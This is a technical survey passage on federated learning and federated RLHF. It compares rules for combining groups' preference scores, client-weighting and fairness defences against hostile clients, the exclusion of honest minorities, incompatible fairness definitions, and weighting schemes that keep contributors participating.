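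$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to question x, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this training. KL measures how differently the two models answer, and κ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The usual training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which updates the model in small steps.

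In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) replaced the single reward with one from each group. The server has the current model answer a batch of questions, then sends the questions and answers to every group. Each group scores the answers on its own machines and returns only the scores. The server combines them into one reward per answer and updates the model with PPO.

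The groups send no gradients, so the server has no individual updates to inspect. They contribute only their opinions, so a hospital taking part this way could influence how the model answers, but the model would not learn any medicine from the hospital's patient records.

*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting preferences from many users without moving their data. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) combines clients' scores into one reward for models that answer questions about images.

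### Predicting what a group would prefer

People can't score every answer in a training run, so each group uses a small model called PluralLLM to predict its members' preferences. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained it on the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, which record what share of people in each country chose each answer. The model learns to predict a group's shares for some questions from its recorded shares for others.

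The groups use FedAvg to train PluralLLM together, so they all have the same parameters. The model's predictions differ between groups because each group supplies a few of its own survey results as examples. Those examples are in effect the group's value profile. Like a description written from past ratings, they probably won't reveal the group's objections to things they don't cover.

PluralLLM scored about 4% better than a centrally trained version on groups left out of training, and it was about equally fair. Srewa and colleagues also report that it converged 46% faster, in 634 rounds instead of 1,180. However, each federated round included six passes of local training and each central round only one, so PluralLLM probably needed more computation.

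### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose three groups each give three possible answers to a question a score from 0 to 1. For each answer, the average rule uses the mean of the groups' scores, the minimum rule uses the lowest, and the maximum rule uses the highest. The adaptive rule gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far.

| Answer | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average | Minimum | Maximum | Adaptive |
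|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.116 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | **0.50** | 0.60 | **0.177** |
| Z | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.20 | **0.95** | 0.098 |

The average favours X, which C strongly dislikes. The maximum favours Z, which only A likes. The minimum and adaptive rules both favour Y.

The adaptive scores in the table assume that A, B and C have received running average rewards h_g of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The rule turns these into weights and combines the current scores r_g of the N groups as follows:

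$$w_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{k} e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}},\qquad r=\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_g e^{\,w_g r_g}\Big)$$

The weights are 9%, 24% and 67%. Because the exponents are small, the result is close to the weighted average of the scores divided by the number of groups. That makes the adaptive scores much lower than the others, but the server rescales the rewards before each update, so the difference doesn't matter.

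The adaptive rule switches to the plain average when the groups' scores are already similar. It measures similarity with a fairness index, the average over questions of 1/(1 + CoV²), where CoV is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. This expression equals 0.99 for answer Y and 0.74 for answer X. Srewa and colleagues switch when the index reaches 0.9.

### Why the minimum is not a veto

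The minimum rule is the closest equivalent here to strict all-profile screening, because a low score from one group gives an answer a low reward, however much the other groups like it. But the rule only ranks answers by their lowest group score and doesn't forbid any.

A veto needs a cut-off. If any score below 0.3 disqualified an answer, X and Z would fail and Y would pass. With a cut-off of 0.55, all three would fail and the model would learn nothing from the question. Under the minimum rule, the model always learns something, because PPO compares each reward with a predicted reward. If answers to a question usually have a minimum score of 0.05, an answer with a minimum of 0.2 becomes more likely, even if C finds both unacceptable.

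A group can make the minimum rule work more like a veto by scoring strategically. If group C gives 0 to whatever it forbids and 1 to everything else, forbidden answers get the lowest possible reward, and the other groups decide among the rest. But if C gives 0 to everything, every answer gets the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. The rule also requires all groups to score on the same scale; otherwise, the harshest grader would set nearly every reward. The Pew experiments prevent this by using the same formula for every group.

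### Results on the Pew questions

Srewa and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on 2,554 multiple-choice questions about subjects such as politics, religion and technology. They treated each country as a group. One question was whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, too little, or about the right amount. The model either predicts the share of people choosing each option or ranks the options by popularity. The instructions refer only to "a typical group", so the model has to give one answer that suits every country.

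One measure for predicted shares is the Wasserstein distance, which is lower when the model's prediction is closer to the group's shares. Ordinary fine-tuning on population-averaged answers left an average distance of 0.10. Further training on a Wasserstein reward reduced it to 0.03 with the maximum rule and 0.05 with the adaptive, minimum and average rules. For the worst-served country, the distance was 0.07 with the maximum rule and 0.06 with the other three. When the groups scored answers by cosine similarity instead, all four rules reached a distance of 0.05 on average and 0.06 for the worst-served country.

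The Wasserstein results don't cleanly test the minimum rule. The paper defines this reward as the distance itself, so taking the minimum selects the group with the smallest distance, which is the best-served one. The predictions improved, so the software must have reversed the scale, but the paper doesn't specify whether it did so before or after taking the minimum.

The ranking task avoids this problem because all its scores are higher when the match is better. Its Borda score gives 4 points for correctly placing the most popular of four options, then 3, 2 and 1 for the following places, and divides the total by 10. A model that swaps only the middle two options scores 0.5, while a random ranking scores 0.25 on average. The table shows the Borda score for the worst-served country after training with each of three rewards: the Borda score itself, Kendall's tau (which measures how well two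 rankings agree) and a binary reward for an exact match. Before this training, the score was 0.41.

| Training reward | Adaptive | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Binary | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The minimum rule never did best for the worst-served country, and with two of the three rewards it did not change that country's score. With the Borda reward, it also had the lowest score for the average country, 0.53 against 0.61 for the adaptive rule. Most of the differences are only a few hundredths, and the paper gives no range over repeated runs, so the order of the rules could easily change. Still, it is surprising that the maximum rule, which ignores badly served groups, did at least as well for the worst-served country as the minimum rule with all three rewards.

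One possible reason is that the minimum rule takes the lowest score for each answer, while the results use each country's average over all questions. Suppose one country scores 0.45 on everything, and two others alternate between 0.2 and 0.9, so that one of them is always at 0.2. The first country has the lowest average, but the minimum rule never uses its score.

In Srewa and colleagues' table, the adaptive rule with the Borda reward scores 0.61 for the average country and 0.45 for the worst-served country, where the plain average scores 0.47. Their text, however, describes about 0.61 as the highest worst-group score. The two rules match in many other cells of the table, which makes sense because the adaptive rule becomes a plain average whenever the fairness index reaches 0.9.

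Srewa and colleagues warn that the Pew data "may be relatively conducive to cross-group alignment". The small differences between the rules are consistent with this, since almost any rule works when groups want similar things. A cooperative divided over insurance scoring would be a much harder test.

### A second test with more models

In *APPA*, the same researchers raised the switching threshold to 0.99 so that the adaptive rule would stay active longer. They tested the rule on three small models, using the Pew questions and a survey of demographic groups in the United States. The scores below are for the worst-served group in five of the twelve settings, and higher is better for all of them.

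| Setting | Before RLHF | Minimum | Average | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Pew, shares | 0.779 | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.843 |
| Qwen, Pew, shares | 0.724 | 0.786 | 0.706 | 0.809 |
| Gemma, Pew, ranking | 0.329 | 0.420 | 0.359 | 0.461 |
| Llama, Pew, ranking | 0.450 | 0.431 | 0.417 | 0.487 |
| Llama, US groups, ranking | 0.253 | 0.294 | 0.270 | 0.285 |

The minimum rule gave the worst-served group a higher score than the average did in all six ranking settings, by 0.003 to 0.061. For predicted shares, it did much better on Qwen with the Pew questions but slightly worse on Gemma and Llama. Training with the minimum rule can still leave the worst-served group worse off than before. For Llama on the Pew ranking task, that group's score fell from 0.450 to 0.431.

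The adaptive rule usually scored highest, but fairer weighting can't fully explain this. For Gemma in the first row, the adaptive rule also had a higher average over all groups than the average rule (0.861 against 0.839), even though the average rule optimises that average. Either the adaptive rewards are easier to learn from for some other reason, or the difference is partly due to chance.

### Voting on answers

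Another approach uses only people's comparisons between answers, as in an election. In *EGGROLL-IPO*, Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues train a shared model from many participants who each return a single number per step. They point out that the simplest way of combining preferences amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each answer points based on its place in each person's ranking.

Suppose three people rank the answers P, Q, R and two people rank them Q, R, P. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, P gets 6 points and Q gets 7, so Q wins, although three of the five prefer P to Q. Without R, P would have won. Lamerton and colleagues instead train towards the maximal lottery. This rule picks the answer that beats every other by majority, if there is one, and otherwise chooses at random with suitable probabilities. Their method did better than simple point scoring in three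 controlled experiments, including one where the majority preferences formed a cycle.

This fixes a fault in averaging, but it protects a minority with strong objections even less than averaging does. If P is the answer that scores insurance applicants, two hospitals that find it intolerable lose to three members who slightly prefer it.

### Balancing objectives within each client

A single participant can also want things that conflict. It may want answers to be both helpful and harmless, for example, but pursuing only one of these goals can produce answers that are harmful or useless. The server could resolve such conflicts, but then each client would have to send it a separate gradient for every objective. In *FIRM* (Nourzad, Roknilamouki et al., 2025), each client resolves the conflicts itself and sends one LoRA update, which the server averages with the others.

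At each local step, a client writes answers, scores them on every objective and computes a gradient g_j for each one. It then chooses weights λ_j, which are nonnegative and sum to 1, by solving

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \Big\lVert \sum_j \lambda_j g_j \Big\rVert^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\lambda\rVert^2$$

The first term finds the shortest weighted combination of the gradients. To a first approximation, a step along that combination makes none of the objectives worse. This is similar to server-side correction, except that here the conflict is among a single client's objectives.

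With only the first term, small differences in the data can produce very different weights. Suppose one client's gradients are (1, 0) for helpfulness and (1, 0.1) for harmlessness. The shortest combination puts all the weight on helpfulness. A second client has the same harmlessness gradient, but random variation in its sample makes its helpfulness gradient (1.01, 0). Its shortest combination puts all the weight on harmlessness. The two helpfulness gradients differ by 0.01, but the resulting updates differ by 0.1. Nourzad and colleagues call this problem disagreement drift.

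The second term penalises uneven weights. With β = 0.05, the first client puts 42% of the weight on harmlessness and the second 58%, and their updates differ by less than 0.02. A very large β would make the weights equal, and the combined step could then harm one of the objectives.

In an experiment with two clients and no second term, the weights fluctuated erratically, the helpfulness reward levelled off near 0.46, and harmlessness stayed low. With β = 0.05, the weights were steadier and the rewards were better. Nourzad and colleagues also derive a limit on the drift, which shrinks as β or the batch size grows but rises quickly with the number of objectives. The limit is eight times as large with eight objectives as with two, which would be a drawback for a group that made every principal's value a separate objective.

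The main experiments used eight clients and Llama 3.2 1B. FIRM did about as well as or better than a method in which the server sets the weights for everyone. In a test with a third objective, conciseness, the rewards changed as follows:

| Reward | Before training | FIRM | Server sets weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Harmlessness | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Conciseness | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

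With an 8-billion-parameter Llama and two clients, FIRM raised helpfulness from 0.48 to 0.70 and harmlessness from 0.08 to 0.11. In both cases, helpfulness gained the most and harmlessness the least. The method searches for a point where no small change would improve every objective at once, but a model at such a point can still score poorly on one of them.

Although the objectives in these experiments conflict, none of the experiments involves stakeholders who disagree with each other. In one test, half the clients used a different reward model for helpfulness, and training went almost exactly as before. But both reward models were meant to measure the same thing, and all the clients used the same measure of harmlessness.

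A client can also set FIRM to favour one objective. Nourzad and colleagues compare how three versions of the model answered someone who asked whether they could shoot an intruder. The version that favoured harmlessness answered no and suggested calling the police. The balanced version advised consulting a lawyer. The version that favoured helpfulness began with "Certainly" and added cautions afterwards. The client sends only its update, so the other members would not see how it had weighted the objectives.

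### Preferences and prohibitions

The hospital wants its requirement on insurance scoring to take priority over other considerations. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines this kind of priority: requirement A is lexically prior to requirement B if we must uphold A no matter how many times we have to violate B. A reward that adds up everyone's scores gives no requirement this priority. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes the same criticism of single-number rewards in general, since a high enough score for usefulness can offset a severe violation.

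How much this matters depends on the rule for combining scores. At the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, the odds of one answer over another are their original odds multiplied by e^(Δr/κ), where Δr is the difference in reward. Suppose κ is 0.05, a forbidden answer originally appears 5% of the time, and one of ten groups scores it 0 and the permitted answer 1. If the other nine score both answers 0.8, the average rewards differ by 0.1, and the forbidden answer still appears about 0.7% of the time. If the nine instead each score the forbidden answer 0.12 higher than the permitted one, it becomes more common than before.

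Under the minimum rule with the nine groups indifferent, the rewards are 0 and 0.8, and the forbidden answer almost disappears. So a group that can recognise what it forbids, and whose scores the server takes at face value, can get close to a prohibition. (Srewa and colleagues also use κ = 0.05 but rescale the rewards, so the exact figures would differ in their system.)

Even then, the prohibition may fail if violations are rare or uncertain. *SARC* (2026) gives an example in which a risky action earns a high reward and only occasionally breaks the rule. If the action gains 0.2 and breaks the rule one time in a thousand, the penalty must exceed 200 to outweigh the gain. No group could impose such a penalty, because the groups' scores run only from 0 to 1. Very large penalties also make training numerically unstable.

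*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) proves that no fixed penalty can guarantee a permitted choice if the other values can grow without limit. When those values are limited, a large enough penalty can work. If nine groups can each prefer a forbidden answer by at most 1 point, the tenth group would need a penalty above 9 to outweigh them when the scores are averaged.

One compromise is to optimise some preferences and set minimum levels for others, as in the constrained form of RLHF that *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies. This stops the most popular objective from completely overriding the others. But if the minimum applies to the average over all answers, individual answers can still fall below it. For example, a model can meet a required average of 0.95 by scoring 1 on nineteen answers and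 0 on the twentieth.

A firmer method is to remove the forbidden options before comparing the rest. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes this order for constraints such as privacy and consent. A cooperative could have a checker discard forbidden answers, then use the groups' scores to choose among the rest. It would need a fallback, such as a refusal, for questions where the checker discards every answer. Because the checker leaves the model's parameters unchanged, it would have to run wherever the model runs, and a member with its own copy of the model could switch the checker off.

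Training on scores changes the parameters, but only in response to answers the model gives during training. If the server's questions never mention insurance, the hospital never scores an answer about it. Even with suitable questions, a forbidden answer that the model gives once in 10,000 times has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 answers. The hospital would therefore need to add its own questions to the batch, including some designed to provoke the behaviour it forbids.

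A prohibition is easier to learn from people's preferences when everyone shares it. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that a system can learn a common safety rule from ordinary comparisons if every user strongly dislikes breaking it, even though their other preferences vary. That could work for instructions on making weapons, which most members would reject. It wouldn't work for insurance scoring in a group that includes an insurer, because the members' comparisons would conflict.

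## Fairness requirements and the exclusion of honest minorities

A requirement to treat demographic groups equally is easier to enforce than a ban on insurance scoring, because a program can measure whether the model meets the requirement. A lender might require the model to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group. The gap between two groups' shares is called the equal opportunity difference. If the model approves 90% of the creditworthy men and 70% of the creditworthy women, the gap is 0.2.

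*Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap to set each client's weight. It is meant to guard against a client that deliberately makes the shared model less fair while keeping its accuracy normal. An accuracy check would miss such a client, so the server has to check fairness directly.

### Weighting clients by a fairness score

Each client trains as usual, measures the gap F_k of its trained model on its own data, and sends this number to the server with its update. The server then gives client *k* the weight

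$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)}, \qquad \eta > 1$$

Suppose three clients report gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18. With η = 1.01, their weights are 9%, 44% and 47%. With η = 1.32, they are 17%, 41% and 42%, so a larger η penalizes large gaps less.

If the other scores stay the same, a client that becomes less fair gets a lower weight. No weight reaches zero, because η is greater than 1. Trivedi and colleagues want every client to keep some weight because a client with an unfair model may be the only one that serves a minority group, and excluding it would remove that group's data. They concede that a client with a weight of 0.5% contributes little to any one round.

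A client could make up for a small weight by sending a very large update. The server therefore limits every update to length C, so client *k* can move the model by at most ω_k C in a round. In the example, the least fair client can move it by at most 0.09C, compared with 0.33C under equal weights. In the experiments, the limit also shortened between 9% and 31% of honest clients' updates, depending on the dataset and method.

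The researchers checked the algebra with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. But the guarantee limits how far a client can move the model, not how unfair the model becomes, because a small move in a bad direction can still do harm.

### How well the weighting worked

Trivedi and colleagues tested Fairis on two credit datasets and one census dataset, using three clients, one of them hostile. They varied how strongly the hostile client favoured unfairness over accuracy. The table shows the hostile client's weight at η = 1.01 (an equal share would be 0.333) and the difference between its accuracy and the same client's accuracy in a run without an attack.

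| Strength | Taiwan Credit: weight | Accuracy difference | Adult Income: weight | Accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.268 | 0.012 | 0.343 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.198 | 0.005 | 0.335 | 0.183 |
| 1 | 0.152 | 0.038 | 0.336 | 0.238 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.111 | 0.183 | 0.201 |

On Taiwan Credit, Fairis worked as intended. At strength 0.5, it cut the hostile client's weight by 41%, even though that client's accuracy was almost normal. On Adult Income, the hostile client got slightly more than an equal share of the weight at the three lower strengths. Fairis gives more than an equal share to any client whose gap is below the average, and the honest clients' gaps on Adult Income were so large that the hostile client looked fair by comparison.

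Reducing the hostile client's weight did not reliably help the honest clients. At the highest strength, their average gap was 0.409 with Fairis and 0.485 with FedAvg on Taiwan Credit, and 0.510 and 0.519 on Adult Income. For German Credit, the paper's table shows Fairis slightly behind FedAvg, while its text shows Fairis slightly ahead.

With ten clients and no attack, Fairis produced larger gaps than FedAvg on both Taiwan Credit (0.467 against 0.426) and Adult Income (0.251 against 0.209). A cooperative could therefore use it to limit a saboteur but shouldn't expect it to make a model fairer when there is no attack.

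The method depends on clients reporting their gaps honestly, since a client that falsely reports zero gets the largest possible weight. Yoon's cooperative has to trust its members in the same way. Authenticating a report would only establish who sent it, so Trivedi and colleagues suggest having clients prove they calculated the gap correctly, but leave this to future work.

Unfairness across the whole population can go undetected even when every score is honest. Suppose one bank has 99 creditworthy applicants from group X and one from group Y, and the model approves them all. A second bank has one from X and 99 from Y, and the model rejects them all. Each bank reports a gap in approval rates of zero. Across both banks, the model approves 99% of group X and 1% of group Y, a gap of 0.98. The Lean proofs include a case with exactly this gap. *FedFACT* (2025) distinguishes local fairness, measured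 on each client's data, from global fairness, measured on all clients' data together.

Honest clients can also lose influence when their minority samples are small. If a hospital has only five minority patients who should get a positive result, one mistake changes its measured gap by 0.2. If two other clients have gaps of zero and η = 1.01, that mistake would cut the hospital's weight from 33% to 29%.

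### Treating unusual updates as harmful

Most defences against hostile clients don't measure a value at all. They look for updates that differ from the rest. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of the clients' updates separately for each parameter. Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its nearest neighbours, keeps the update with the smallest total and discards all the others. (Multi-Krum, which Tao and colleagues tested, averages several of the best-ranked updates.)

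Suppose five hospitals of equal size train a model with two parameters. The first helps with common diseases and the second with a rare disease that only hospital E treats.

| Hospital | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| E | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.4 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The average moves the second parameter by 0.4 in every round, so the model gradually learns about the rare disease. The median doesn't move it at all. It would still be zero if E had sent 200 instead of 2, which is why people use the median against saboteurs. Krum, set to tolerate one hostile client, adds up each update's squared distances to its two nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the smallest total. E's total is 7.66 and no other hospital's is above 0.04, so Krum keeps A's or D's update. Under the median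 or Krum, E can send the same honest update for a hundred rounds without any effect. For the median to move the second parameter substantially, three of the five hospitals would have to treat the disease.

Real hospitals differ in this way. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested such rules on three medical datasets divided by the hospital or region the records came from. ("Byzantine" is the usual term for clients that may send anything.) On heart disease records, rules such as the median discounted the smallest hospital, which held 6% of the data. On the breast cancer and skin image datasets, they tended to discount the larger institutions. The discounting depended on how unusual an institution's updates were, so having plenty of data did not protect it.

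Weighting the median by the amount of data lets a client with more than half the data determine the result alone, as one skin clinic with 53.4% of the training images could. Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one hostile client, so the smallest groups can't use it.

Malkani also measured how much accuracy the model loses when a contributor's honest data is missing. Without the largest contributor's data, accuracy under the rules that ignore data size fell by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points on the skin images and 15.0 to 19.1 on the heart records. These runs left the contributor out, so the losses also indicate how much accuracy would fall if a rule excluded it by mistake. When the largest skin clinic attacked, the attack itself lowered accuracy under these rules by only another 2.3 to 3.8 points.

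According to the survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), distance-based filters assume that clients hold similar data. *ProDiGy* (2025) adds that hostile updates become harder to distinguish from honest ones as clients' data become more different.

The majority can also be the clients sending biased data. Wu, Curtis and Robinson (2026), in *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning*, studied five clients that each send the server one processed dataset. When three of the five sent biased data, a method that favours clients near the median loss gave those three a weight of 0.31 each and the two fair clients 0.04 each. The researchers instead chose the weights by training a model and testing its accuracy and fairness on a small trusted dataset, which gave the two fair clients 0.50 each and the others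 zero.

In a more realistic test with law school records, the researchers' method reduced the gap in predicted pass rates between racial groups to 0.040, compared with 0.495 for the median-based method, but its accuracy was lower (84.7% versus 87.9%). The server needs trusted examples from every client's population, which it may not have. The "unreliable" clients in this test had sent their real records without correcting them for bias. They may have been honest, but they had almost no influence on the model, and the researchers left these clients' test data out of the results.

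### Rare attacks and privacy noise

Privacy protection can make a minority's contribution even harder to recognise. In differentially private training, each client limits the influence of any one record and adds random noise, so nobody can learn much about that record from the update. A smaller privacy budget, ε, means more noise. A rare kind of example already produces a weak signal, and the noise can hide it or make the update look unusual enough that a filter suppresses it.

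In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in software that detects attacks on computer networks. They divided 175,341 records evenly among ten clients, added privacy noise and combined the updates by median. They tested this with zero, two and four hostile clients. They measured fairness as the detection rate for the worst-detected of nine kinds of attack divided by the rate for the best-detected, and aimed for at least 0.8.

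Without privacy noise or hostile clients, this ratio was 0.750. With strong privacy (ε = 1), it fell to 0.205. The overall F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, fell much less, from 0.954 to 0.738. The model detected only 52.5% of Shellcode attacks and 20% of Worms, the two rarest kinds. With weaker privacy (ε = 3), it detected 80% to 100% of Worms.

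Tory and colleagues hypothesize that privacy noise makes honest updates about rare attacks overlap with hostile ones, so that the median suppresses both. They call this "geometric indistinguishability". They did not measure the overlap, and their results only weakly support the hypothesis. At ε = 1, detection of the rare attacks was about the same with and without hostile clients. Every private run used the median, so the results can't separate its effect from the noise's, and the noise alone might explain the whole loss in detection.

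The Worms figures come from only five examples, so 20% means the model detected one. An earlier set of runs had a far lower F1 score, 0.007 at ε = 1, mostly because the learning rate was too high for the amount of noise. Dividing the data evenly probably made the task easier than it would be in practice, where one organisation might be the only one to see a given attack, which would put it in hospital E's position with noise added.

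### Distinguishing rare data from wrong labels

A server can also measure the shared model's loss on each client's data. But Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *FedPCA* that a high loss is ambiguous. It can mean that the client has rare data the model hasn't learned enough about, or that the client's labels are wrong and don't match the model's correct answers. Methods that help clients with high losses therefore end up promoting wrong labels, while methods that suppress high losses also suppress rare data.

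FedPCA adds a second measurement that doesn't use the client's labels. It groups a client's examples by the model's internal representation of them and measures how far apart the groups are. If the groups are far apart, the model can distinguish the examples and its loss should be low, so a high loss suggests wrong labels. If they are close together, the data is difficult for the model, and a high loss suggests rare data.

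The server uses both numbers to sort clients into three groups: common data, rare data and wrong labels. It either drops the data of the third group or keeps only the examples on which the model is very confident, replacing their labels with the model's own predictions. The weights are

$$w_k \propto \hat N_k\, r_k\, e^{-q S_k}$$

where N̂_k is the number of examples kept, r_k is how reliable their labels seem and S_k is the separation score. With q = 1, a client whose score is lower by 1 gets 2.7 times as much weight per example, so clients with difficult data count for more.

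In the experiments, a minority of clients had images with added visual noise, which stood in for rare data, and some of the other clients had wrong labels. The table covers the case where every label in the mislabelled clients was wrong. It shows percentage accuracy on whichever kind of image the model handled worse. q-FedAvg gives more weight to clients with high losses.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Brain scans | Skin images |
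|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 64.0 | 74.4 | 37.8 |
| q-FedAvg | 65.7 | 75.4 | 43.4 |
| q-FedAvg with a median | 63.1 | 73.0 | 38.7 |
| FedPCA, dropping suspect data | 79.8 | 80.2 | 54.4 |

Adding a median to q-FedAvg worsened its results on all three datasets, although the difference on CIFAR-10 was within the normal variation between runs. FedPCA did better than all ten comparison methods. Separating out the suspect clients seems to account for much of this advantage, because dropping their data also raised the CIFAR-10 scores of four other methods by 8 to 16 points.

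Visual noise is a crude substitute for an unusual population, so the sorting may be less reliable with real minorities. It would also go wrong when clients disagree about values. If one of the two camps in Sattler and colleagues' example about glasses is small, the shared model learns the majority's taste. The model can easily distinguish faces with glasses from those without, so the small camp's examples are well separated, but their labels contradict the model's predictions. FedPCA treats this combination as a sign of wrong labels, so the server would discard the camp's data or relabel some of it to match the majority's opinion.

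### Conflicting definitions of fairness

A group that agrees on the need for fairness still has to decide what to measure. In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 121 papers and argue that many never specify whom their definition of fairness should protect. Equal accuracy across clients protects institutions, while equal treatment of demographic groups protects the people the model makes decisions about. Rewards in proportion to contribution, as in Yoon's cooperative, mainly protect the system from members who do no work, and they can penalise an institution whose data is unusual because the institution serves a minority. If that institution then gets a worse model, this harms its patients or customers.

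These aims can conflict within one project. Taik and colleagues describe banks that jointly train a fraud detector. The banks want it to work well for all of them, customers need it to treat groups equally within each bank, and competing banks want a return that reflects their contribution. Maximising overall performance may favour the larger banks, and enforcing equal treatment within each bank may reduce overall accuracy.

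Some definitions of group fairness are mathematically incompatible, as *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes. Suppose 100 people from group X and 100 from group Y apply for loans, and 60 of the first group and 30 of the second would repay. Three principals each have a requirement:

- The first wants the model to approve the same share of each group.
- The second wants it to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay.
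- The third wants approved borrowers from both groups to repay equally often.

Any two of these requirements can be met together. Approving exactly the 90 people who would repay satisfies the second and third principals. Approving those 90 and another 30 people from group Y who would not repay satisfies the first and second. Approving 30 people from each group, all of whom would repay, satisfies the first and third.

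No useful model can meet all three requirements. If the model approves a share *a* of each group and a share *t* of those in each group who would repay, the repayment rates among approved borrowers are 0.6*t*/*a* and 0.3*t*/*a*. The first is twice the second, so they are equal only if *t* is zero, which means that the model approves nobody who would repay. The feasible region therefore contains only useless models, however the updates are corrected. The principals would have to allow some tolerance or drop a requirement.

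Cui, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning*, let clients set different tolerances. Each client *k* has a fairness budget ε_k, and the gap on its own data must not exceed it:

$$\Delta_k(h) \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every client } k$$

The fairness gap can be the difference in approval rates or the equal opportunity difference. Within each client's limit on this gap, the method first reduces the loss of the worst-served client, then improves the average without increasing any client's loss. Cui and colleagues report that it achieved fairness and more even performance across clients on artificial and real data. The method comes close to giving each principal its own constraint, but the clients all use the same definition of fairness and differ only in how large a gap they accept.

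Cui and colleagues also point out that some model always satisfies every budget, because a model that gives everybody the same answer has no gap. A lender has no use for such a model, so this guarantee helps little when the budgets are tight. The model wouldn't satisfy the third principal either, because if it approves everyone, 60% of group X repay and 30% of group Y do.

A group may have some room for choice before it has to sacrifice accuracy. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) compares 50 models with nearly the same overall performance on census data from five clients. The models' accuracy and fairness gaps varied more for some clients than for others. A cooperative could therefore have every principal test several models that perform about equally well overall before choosing one. But *pFedFair* (2025) shows that when clients' populations differ, the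 most accurate way to approve equal shares of each group can differ between clients, even if they all agree on what counts as a correct answer. In that case, no single shared model can be the best fair model for everyone.

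## Keeping contributors whose demands conflict

If no single model suits every contributor, those the shared model serves worst have a reason to leave. FedAvg assumes that every client will accept the shared model and return an update whenever the server requests one. But a hospital that pays for its own computing, staff and legal work may stop participating once its own model performs better on its patients than the shared one.

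*Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes FedUCA, a method for clients that take part only if the shared model serves them better than their own. The server adjusts the weights in the average to keep clients from leaving, without paying them. The clients' thresholds concern only accuracy, but a principal could express a value as the same kind of condition for staying.

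### What each client reports

With ordinary averaging, the server finds out that a client has rejected the model but not what would have kept it. FedUCA's server tells each client the weight α_k that it had in the last average. The client can then subtract its own model θ_k from the shared model θ and recover what the others produced without it:

$$\theta_{-k} = \frac{\theta - \alpha_k\theta_k}{1-\alpha_k}$$

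Next, the client trains a new model of its own and blends it with θ_{-k}, giving its own model a share *r*. It measures the accuracy of several blends on data it has kept out of training. Accuracy usually peaks somewhere between *r* = 0 (only the others' model) and *r* = 1 (only its own), because each model has learned something the other lacks. The client fits a simple curve to these measurements:

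$$u_k(r) = -a_k r^2 + b_k r + c_k$$

It sends the server the three coefficients and a threshold γ_k, the lowest accuracy it will accept. It bases this threshold on the accuracy of its own new model. The fitted curves accounted for about 83% of the variation in measured accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Suppose a client's curve is 0.60 + 0.6*r* − 0.5*r*², where *r* is the client's weight in the blend. The others' model is right 60% of the time and the client's own model 70%, so its threshold is 70%. The best blend, at *r* = 0.6, reaches 78%. A blend beats the client's own model only if the client's weight is above 20%. If ten clients all have this curve and the server weights them equally, each gets 65.5% and all ten decline. The weights must add up to 100%, so the server could satisfy at most four of them.

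### How the server sets the weights

The server looks for weights that put every client above its threshold. Often there are none, so it allows each client a shortfall t_k, known as a slack variable, and tries to keep the shortfalls small. With a single set of weights, the problem is

$$\min \ \tfrac12\sum_k t_k^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad u_k(\alpha_k) \ge \gamma_k + \epsilon - t_k,\quad t_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1$$

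where ε is a safety margin.

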